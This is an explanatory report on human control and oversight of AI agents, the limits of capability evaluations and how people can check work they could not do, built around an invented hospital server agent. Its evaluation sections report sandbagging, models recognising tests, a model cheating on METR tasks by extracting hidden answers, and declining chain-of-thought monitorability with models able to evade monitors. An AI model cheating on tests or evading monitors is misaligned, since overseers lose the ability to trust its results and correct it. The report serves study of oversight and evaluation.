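# Human control of AI systems that people cannot fully evaluate, and who is responsible for it

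## What do control, oversight and evaluation of an AI system mean?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's power to start, constrain, change or stop what an AI system does. Human oversight means watching and reviewing such a system, with or without the power to step in at once. Both ideas are older than AI. Engineers have long studied how to keep a machine within limits, and writers on management have long studied how a board can supervise a company that it does not run day to day. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, note that most major frameworks for governing AI treat human oversight as indispensable.

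Those frameworks developed when AI systems mostly produced one output at a time, such as a score for a loan applicant or a flag on an X-ray, which a person could review and then accept or reject. An AI agent, which pursues a goal by using tools and taking many actions in sequence, is harder to supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent.

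In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI agent to administer its servers. The agent installs updates, moves backups, resets passwords, restarts frozen programs and opens or closes access to parts of the network, taking about 10,000 such actions a day. The company that built the agent is its developer, and the hospital group, which uses it, is its deployer. The group has named one of its engineers as the agent's overseer.

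In an eight-hour shift, the engineer has just under three seconds for each action. Even if she worked around the clock, she would have only 8.6 seconds. Spending a minute on each action would take 167 hours of work a day, or about twenty-one engineers. Most actions do not need a minute's thought, but a few matter a great deal, and nothing marks them out in advance. For example, restarting the wrong database can leave a ward without its drug charts.

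### What a system can do, and what it tends to do

An agent like this one is a digital mind, meaning an AI system advanced enough that people ask what it knows, what it wants and what it could do if it tried. People used to ask these questions only about each other. Calling a system a digital mind does not imply that it is conscious.

A system's capability is what it can do under the most favourable conditions anyone can arrange for it, and its propensity is what it tends to do in given conditions. The hospital's agent can delete old backups, since that is part of its job, but no amount of evidence about its skill will show whether it tends to delete the only good copy when the disks fill up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or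 norms.

A capability evaluation is one or more tests of what a system can do. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the system to show its full capability through prompts, tools, time and training, and the result depends heavily on how well they do it. A system that completes a task can do it, but one that fails may be unable to do it, may have been given the wrong tools or too little time, or may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real capability in a test. Readers can therefore learn little from a score alone, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that testers also publish the system version, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success.

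Testing for propensity requires a different design. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, along with mock tools that stand in for a dangerous capability, and records which tools it uses. Because the mock tools supply the capability, the test measures whether the model chooses to use it. One could test the hospital's agent the same way, by giving it a task that would go faster without an audit log and a fake command that appears to erase the log.

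An agent's propensities depend on conditions, so the result of such a test carries over only as far as the simulated hospital resembles the real one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less evaluators know about the conditions an agent will face, the more they have to rely on assessing what it is able to do. For example, if the hospital's agent starts dealing with suppliers' agents whose design the hospital cannot inspect, the hospital can only guess which conditions to simulate.

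### Control and oversight

This report has so far used "control" and "oversight" fairly loosely, and the literature uses them even more loosely. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition borrowed from a study of corporate power. In their account, control operates before or during the system's operation and uses technical and operational means to prevent failure. Oversight takes place either after the fact or at the level of management and policy. It aims to detect failures, repair them, or give somebody a reason to prevent the next one.

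In the hospital, control includes a working stop button and a software rule that keeps the agent away from the intensive-care servers. Oversight includes reading the log on Friday, an outside audit and, on this scheme, the law that makes the hospital pay for damage. If the agent deleted a backup on Tuesday, the person reading the log on Friday may find out, but that helps only if someone can still restore the data.

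Control and oversight are connected. An alarm that flags unusual actions is a form of oversight, but Manheim and Homewood point out that it prevents nothing unless somebody has the control needed to act on it. The distinction between control and oversight also depends on what counts as part of the system. In their example, an inspector at the end of a factory line rejects faulty goods. She oversees the system from outside if it consists only of the machines, but she is a control component of a larger system if it includes her as well. Manheim and Homewood accept that management has to choose between these descriptions, and ask it to state its choice.

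Other writers use these terms differently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring together with intervention, while the Singapore statement gives almost the same definition for "control". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines control in terms of oversight, as the ability to oversee a system after training and to adjust or halt it. None of these usages is wrong, but Manheim and Homewood's has the advantage of making one kind of failure easy to describe. In their terms, a hospital could have excellent oversight but hardly any control if it kept a complete and accurate record of damage that nobody was able to stop.

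### Where the person stands

Designers usually describe arrangements for human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action, carries it out and takes in the result. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system and can interrupt it. A person over the loop sets limits beforehand and inspects the results afterwards. A person off the loop plays no part in the system's operation.

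The spatial picture is a bit vague. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the action doesn't happen, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it goes ahead, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. Baum and Laux also discuss an older scale of automation that includes both cases. At level five, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to object and then acts, so an action can go ahead because the human failed to respond.

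One person can hold different positions for different functions of the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, but a driver who can set its sensitivity in advance still has some influence over it. Baum and Laux class this as an "anticipatory" variety of being on the loop, while others treat it as a separate position, over the loop.

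*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action the strongest but slowest form of oversight, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many actions to approve. Watching the system requires vigilance, which fades. Setting limits and reviewing totals works at any volume, but the reviewer learns late about harm to a particular patient. The work therefore recommends combining the three according to the stakes. In the hospital, that might mean approval for anything that affects intensive care, alarms for actions with moderate stakes, and limits with a weekly review for the rest.

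For agents, Baum and colleagues would move most of the human effort over the loop. A person writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a matter back to a person. Afterwards the person inspects what happened and revises the document. Their reasons are speed and the fact that some harms are invisible in any single action. In their example, an agent manages a professor's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is sensible, but over a week most of them fall on her students, who tend to ask at short notice. A person reviewing the refusals one by one could easily approve them all.

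Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with Baum and colleagues that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it, but disagree about how much a person can usefully settle in advance. Because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that somebody has to judge its conduct while it runs, and that developers should build systems that make this humanly possible. The two proposals are partly compatible, since Baum and colleagues keep live intervention for the cases that the written limits single out.

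A person can also hold one of these positions without overseeing the system. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who has been prepared for the task and can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. If the engineer clicks "approve" 10,000 times a day, she is in the loop but does not meet this definition. The hospital's paperwork does not settle which position she holds, and her position probably varies. She is on the loop when an alarm reaches her and over it when she revises the agent's permissions. When her phone is off at night, she can neither approve nor stop anything.

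### Two senses of responsibility

The engineer's appointment makes her responsible for the agent, in the sense that she has a duty to look after it from then on. People can also be responsible for something that has already happened. If the agent cuts off a ward's access to its records on Thursday and a patient is harmed, asking whether the engineer is responsible for that means asking whether she is open to blame, or at least owes an explanation.

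Either can easily occur without the other. She may have neglected her duty for months and, by luck, caused no harm. Or she may have done everything anyone could expect of her on the day the patient was harmed. Baum and colleagues hold that, even in the second case, whoever sets an agent's limits must explain and justify the outcome to those affected, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability, which applies whether or not there was any fault and is weaker than blame, so it needs a weaker basis.

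Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse combination, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. This looks like human control from the outside. With three seconds per action, the engineer may well be in that situation, whatever is in her job description.

### The argument

The difficulty can now take the form of a short argument.

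1. A person is responsible for what a system does only if that person has control over it and knows enough about what it is doing.
2. Control over a system requires knowing what the system can do.
3. That knowledge is becoming harder to get.

If the knowledge fails, control fails with it, and so does the basis for holding anyone responsible.

The first premise is close to ordinary moral thinking, at least about blame. People excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning, but not one who had noticed the brakes were soft. "Meaningful human control" is control of the kind and quality that lets people be rightly held responsible, and much of the debate about it concerns what exactly the first premise requires.

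Manheim and Homewood support the second premise with a basic result of control theory, that controlling a system requires knowledge of it and sufficient feedback from it. Engineers can automate a fuel injector, which runs far too fast for a person to supervise, because they can specify everything it might do. Still, the premise is easy to overstate. The hospital can cut its agent off from the network without knowing how clever the agent is, provided that the agent can't get around the cut. That proviso is a claim about what the agent can do, but a much smaller one than a full account of its abilities. Control seems to require a reliable upper limit on some capabilities, which may be easier to establish than a full account.

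The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from testing. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In a case cited in the Singapore statement, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned it was. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also finds that the existing evidence on capabilities and propensities is scattered and unevenly evaluated, a problem that better scholarship could fix. The argument so far shows that reliable evidence is becoming harder to get, but not that it is out of reach.

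People can respond in four ways. They can recover the missing knowledge, for instance by testing the agent much more thoroughly on a copy of the hospital's servers. They can secure control without that knowledge, for instance by giving the agent credentials that do not give access to the intensive-care systems, so that its skill matters less. They can base responsibility on something other than control and knowledge, for instance by holding the hospital group responsible for any harm because it chose to use the agent. Or they can decide against using the system, in which case the group goes back to human administrators.

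A hospital could combine the first three responses. It could also do none of the four and run the agent anyway. If harm followed, there might be no one who could fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The argument does not include running the agent anyway as a fifth response, because one of its premises is that somebody ought to answer for it when a machine injures a patient.

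## Can people still establish what an advanced AI system is able to do?

The hospital group does not need a full account of its agent's abilities, as long as it knows that the agent cannot get around the cut in the network. To find that out, someone would usually run a capability evaluation, in which testers choose tasks, elicit the system's best work on them, score the results, and infer from the scores what the system can do.

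METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how one non-profit measures what the most advanced models can do, sometimes before their release. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its sequence of actions, and adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set of tasks to remove spurious failures. The model then makes six attempts at each task in a larger, separate set. After the software scores these attempts, reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its text allowance. The process takes at least a week or two, partly because the test machinery tends to break.

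Choosing, eliciting and scoring are laborious, but most of the trouble is in the inference.

### What a success proves

A success in a test proves more than a failure does, because capability means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone can arrange. Call each combination of prompt, tools, time and training a set-up $e$, and let $s(e)$ be the system's success rate at a given task in that set-up. Its capability $C$ at the task is the highest success rate over all possible set-ups, whereas testers only ever try a few of them, $e_1$ to $e_n$:

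$$C = \max_{e} s(e) \;\ge\; \max\{s(e_1), \dots, s(e_n)\}$$

The best test result is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do, and nothing in the formula limits how much more it can do. An upper bound is a claim about every set-up, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs further argument.

A success shows that an AI system can do a task only if the system didn't get the answer by luck. If the system fails in fifty good test set-ups, that is decent evidence that it can't do the task. A handful of failed attempts is weak evidence, because a system that succeeds one time in ten will fail six times in a row slightly more than half the time.

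Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show that a test score can fall far below what a system is able to do. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the test set-up. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other condensed long histories. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

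OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found the same dependence when it tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% in a harness called the Provider Adapter, which has the two features that had helped Sol. The adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at full effort. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

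Which of Astra's two scores to use depends on the purpose. Comparing two models requires the same set-up for both, even if it suits one of them badly. But finding out what Astra can do requires the set-up that suits it best, so 62.7% was too low for that purpose. If ARC Prize had run only the standard harness, the result would not have shown that Astra could score 37 points higher. Any other low score could be an underestimate for the same reason.

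### METR's time horizon

A percentage is also hard to interpret because it depends on how hard the questions were. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring capability in units of human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It found that the time people needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, which makes the measure workable.

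METR assumes that the probability of success is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the logarithm of the human time. If $t$ is the time a person needs, this amounts to:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

For each model, METR looks for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the record of successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction $t/h$ is 1 and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other number, $\beta$, says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the task length at which a model succeeds with any other probability $p$:

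$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a model has a horizon of two hours and $\beta$ is 1, it should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length doubles the odds of failure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a slope for METR's original data which implies that the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 per doubling, on average. When METR extended the method to other kinds of work, it left out benchmarks on which this factor was below 1.28 for most models. If longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model, no particular task length is a sensible measure of the limit of its ability.

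People misread the horizon in several ways, most of which METR warns against on its own page. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, so the model should be compared with a new hire or a freelancer rather than an experienced employee.

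A 50% horizon is an average, and a system's success rate can vary widely among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A hospital would most want to know which of its jobs belonged to each group, and it could not learn that from the average.

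It is also unclear whether equal increases in time horizon represent equal improvements in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line assumption. Between about two and thirty minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, so claims that a model was a "big leap" have no firm basis. This seems right, but models can mostly still be ranked. If one model beats another across many tests under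 suitable conditions, it is probably more capable, even if nobody can say by how much.

The measurements of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. METR treats the average for each task as exact, although some averages come from very few people and some tasks have only an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time, meaning how long it takes for the best horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. METR's estimate of the growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than its estimate of any single horizon, though METR may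 have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to check this.

### Where the horizon gives out

To find the 50% point, testers need some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, to 31. Only five took sixteen hours or longer, The Decoder reported in May 2026. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that it considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable. Past that point, a model's position on the chart depends on a few tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

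In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This exposed a different weakness in testing, because the results depended heavily on how METR chose to score such runs.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
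|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

At 2,000 hours of work a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, when it may just have found a shortcut. Counting it as a success treats finding the shortcut as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving these runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have determined the upper part of the curve.

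The cheating is still evidence of a capability, but not of the one METR wanted to measure. Getting at a test's hidden answers is a small-scale version of what an agent would have to do to get around a cut in the hospital's network. A hospital considering Sol might reasonably have learned more from the cheating than from the horizon.

METR has since tried to extend its tests, and on 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)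 reports that Astra can now finish tasks about a working week long, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but these figures come from another outlet, The Information, and deserve some caution.

Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement, according to the same update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures occurred in METR's set-up, so they suggest but do not prove that the models cannot do such tasks. A computer could not check the proposed evaluations, so somebody at METR had to read and judge them, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement.

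### Wrong answers and full marks

Even a test whose questions have definite answers can mismeasure a system if the grading is wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded two faulty problems in the hardest tier. In one of them, the grading program was at fault and had marked down correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

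In May, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the figure rose to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which left 338.

Errors in a test's answer key lower the scores of strong models most, because strong models more often give correct answers that are then marked wrong. The test therefore makes the best systems look weaker than they are and may hide the differences between them. It can also mislead people about progress, because no model can fully close the gap to a perfect score.

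Almost immediately after Epoch AI repaired the test, the best model solved nearly all of its hardest problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier, or all but one of the 43 problems, and says that this is as much as the test can measure. Researchers call such a test saturated. It still gives a lower bound on a model's ability, here a very high one, but it cannot distinguish a model that has only just mastered the problems from one that found them easy.

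The 42% figure is embarrassing, but Epoch AI found and published the errors itself, and correcting them improved the test. Other benchmarks may well have comparable errors that nobody has looked for. Epoch AI's use of AI in the review matters because people had written and vetted the problems carefully and still missed most of the errors.

### Arguments for an upper bound

A developer that wants to release a model, or a hospital that wants to rely on a barrier, needs to know what the system cannot do. Testers have to show not only that the system failed but also that it could not have succeeded, and several kinds of evidence can help.

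Evaluators can judge a new model partly by whether it fits the trend set by earlier models. METR had concluded that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create a risk of automated AI research or of a model copying itself and running beyond human control. It later estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This was about what the trend predicted, and METR knew of no important change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to. It therefore classed the model as a small, low-risk step from one it already considered safe.

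This is a good argument when the margin is wide and the steps are small, but both conditions have become less certain. After spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and includes METR's warning that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain. If the pace has doubled, anyone who extrapolates the old trend will underestimate the next model.

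The trend is also least useful when testers cannot measure a model properly, which is when they most need it. METR could not measure Sol properly, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach the critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety rules. That was probably correct. But a trend can only show what a typical next model would be like. If Sol had been an exception, the trend would not have shown it, and the direct measurement that might have done so had failed.

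Outsiders also often cannot check the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying they were proprietary. OpenAI had to approve the report on Sol before publication. METR says that OpenAI did not use this power to change any conclusion, but that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. So a few people may be able to establish something about a system that everyone else has to take on trust.

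Records of real work can be used to check test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

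Naam uses such records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue against extrapolating from benchmarks. He calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and someone who knows a project needs much less time for a job than the newcomers METR timed. Naam knows this but thinks the gap is too large for these differences to explain. His argument is a strong warning to anyone planning to replace staff, but much weaker evidence of an upper limit on what agents can do. Researchers at OpenAI give agents whatever work comes up, in whatever set-up they happen to use, and have no reason to keep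 trying until they find the best one. Their records show performance in ordinary conditions, which is close to what the hospital needs to estimate how much work the agent will save. But the failures in those records, like any others, don't establish the worst that the agent could do.

#### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it knows the answer but should not give it, testers know that it failed on purpose, but if it tries hard and gets lost, they have some reason to think it incapable. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to help read GPT-5's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR further confidence that the test results were not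 misleading.

Reading a model's written reasoning may be the best help testers have had in setting upper bounds on what it can do, but the method is getting worse. In 2025, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a paper that called it valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted OpenAI's model card for Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. One concern is that a model might shape what it writes. Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of how far a model can control its written reasoning.

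In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI accepts that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. But it adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

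How reassuring that last point is depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure this with a time horizon for tasks that Astra must answer without written reasoning. The 50% point is probably between fifteen and forty minutes of human time, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated thirty minutes for mathematics alone. The paper's estimate is rough because Astra was close to saturating these tasks as well. A few months earlier, the paper's researchers had a median forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. If their new estimate is even roughly right, Astra can do some tasks that would take a person half an hour without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

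A clean test record is also becoming harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because more worrying tendencies would then probably show up too. But METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It doubts that tests before release can distinguish such a model from a better-behaved one without deep access to the developer's systems. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may act differently.

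#### Looking inside

If people cannot rely on what a model writes, they could examine the patterns of activity inside it, which researchers call interpretability. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the internal representations a model can put into words form a "global workspace". In psychology, this term means a shared store of information that many separate processes in a mind can use.

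If that picture is right, it suggests where to look for information that a model is using but has not written down. This would help with a narrow question, such as whether the right answer was present inside the model when it gave a wrong one. One clear finding that it was present would be enough to show that the failure was not genuine.

Using interpretability to show that a model lacks a capability is much harder than using it to show that the model has one. Researchers would have to show that nothing in the network, in any combination and with any prompt, could produce the behaviour, which requires something close to a complete understanding of the network. If they fail to find a capability inside a model, it may still be there, just as it may be when they fail to elicit it. For now, interpretability seems better suited to detecting that a model is holding back than to certifying that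 it has no hidden capabilities.

### What people can still establish

People can still show with high confidence that a system can do a particular task, because one genuine success is enough and they can repeat the test. The hospital could find out within days that its agent can restore a database, close a port or revoke a password. With more time and a good copy of its servers, it could also get a fair idea of how often the agent succeeds, at least while working conditions stay roughly the same.

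The evidence supports moderate confidence in rankings of models. On almost any reading, Astra is more capable than Sol, and Sol is more capable than GPT-5. The evidence supports very little confidence in estimates of how many times more capable one model is than another, or of the exact horizon of any leading model. Such figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November 2026, when thezvi reviewed it in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

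Confidence in an upper limit on a model's general abilities depends on how far its measured abilities fall below that limit. When METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not automate AI research, even its highest estimate of the length of task the model could complete was under six hours, so the judgement would have held even if the estimate had been fairly far off. For the strongest models of late 2026, nobody has a measurement that would support a conclusion about long tasks with that much room for error, and evaluators have only a lower bound and an informed guess.

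The hospital only needs to know whether its agent could get around one particular barrier. Testing can still rank systems fairly well, so the hospital could have a stronger model and skilled people try to break through the barrier on a copy of the network, with plenty of time. If they all fail, the weaker agent would probably fail too, although a weaker system can be better at some specific trick. This gives the hospital an upper bound without anyone having to know how capable the agent is. The method works for any system except the strongest, because there is no stronger model to test the barrier with.

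## Can a person check work that the person could not have done?

Besides learning what its agent can do, the hospital has to judge the work that the agent delivers. People who hope to do this for systems more able than themselves usually rely on the idea that checking is easier than doing. In 1903, for example, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

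According to a well-known story, Cole spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in a few minutes, without knowing how he found them.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls a check bounded if it confirms an answer with little work and without reconstructing it. A student who could never have solved a differential equation can put a proposed solution back into the equation and see whether the two sides match. Other checks are unbounded. Substitution cannot show whether a growing population follows an exponential or a logistic law, or whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Osano argues that judging such things takes about as much competence as doing the work, and often more, because avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting someone else's.

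The hospital's agent produces work of both kinds. If it reports that it has restored a database, the engineer can compare fifty patients' records with an older copy. If it proposes to reorganise the network over five years so that one failure can no longer take down several wards, she has nothing to compare the proposal with. To judge it, she would have to know what a good design looks like and which failures the agent had left out.

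Osano's claim seems slightly too strong, because rejecting work is easier than accepting it. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a plan, and someone who could not have written the plan may well spot one. A nurse might notice that it takes the drug cabinets offline during the night round. To accept the plan, a reviewer has to be confident that it contains no fatal flaw, and that does require something close to full competence. An unqualified reviewer can therefore help screen out bad plans but can't safely give the final approval.

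Osano thinks people have mostly acquired the competence to check work by doing that work themselves. In a field experiment that Osano cites, nearly a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it, while a tutor that gave only hints did not have the same effect. This is a single short study of schoolchildren, but it suggests that people who delegate work too early may never learn to check it.

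### What a formal proof certifies

Checking a mathematical proof can be an open-ended task, but mathematicians can make it a bounded one by writing the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether any reader could follow it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats this as the purest case of trustworthy automated discovery, because the model's judgement plays no part in deciding what counts as proved.

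OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) announced a very large trial of the method. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes a collection of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

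For that 42%, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript's title. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally defined "prime" in Lean so that it included every odd number, the conjecture would become trivial, because one is odd and every even number is one plus an odd number. The kernel would still accept the proof. Such mistakes are common enough that Google DeepMind invites people to report and fix them in its collection of formally stated open problems, according to Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*. The reader also has to check that nobody has added a convenient axiom, as the software company noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

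Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, and it takes a different skill. Someone who understands Goldbach's conjecture can check that a formal version is faithful to it without knowing how to prove it. This is probably the clearest case in which a person can check work they could not have done. Checking gets harder when the definitions are long and technical, as they often are in research.

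#### The theorem and the paper

A Lean proof certifies that a theorem is true, but it need not certify the argument that a reader finds in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. The theorem, which is correct, is that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written "proof" that relied on a false factorisation and asked it to turn that argument into Lean:

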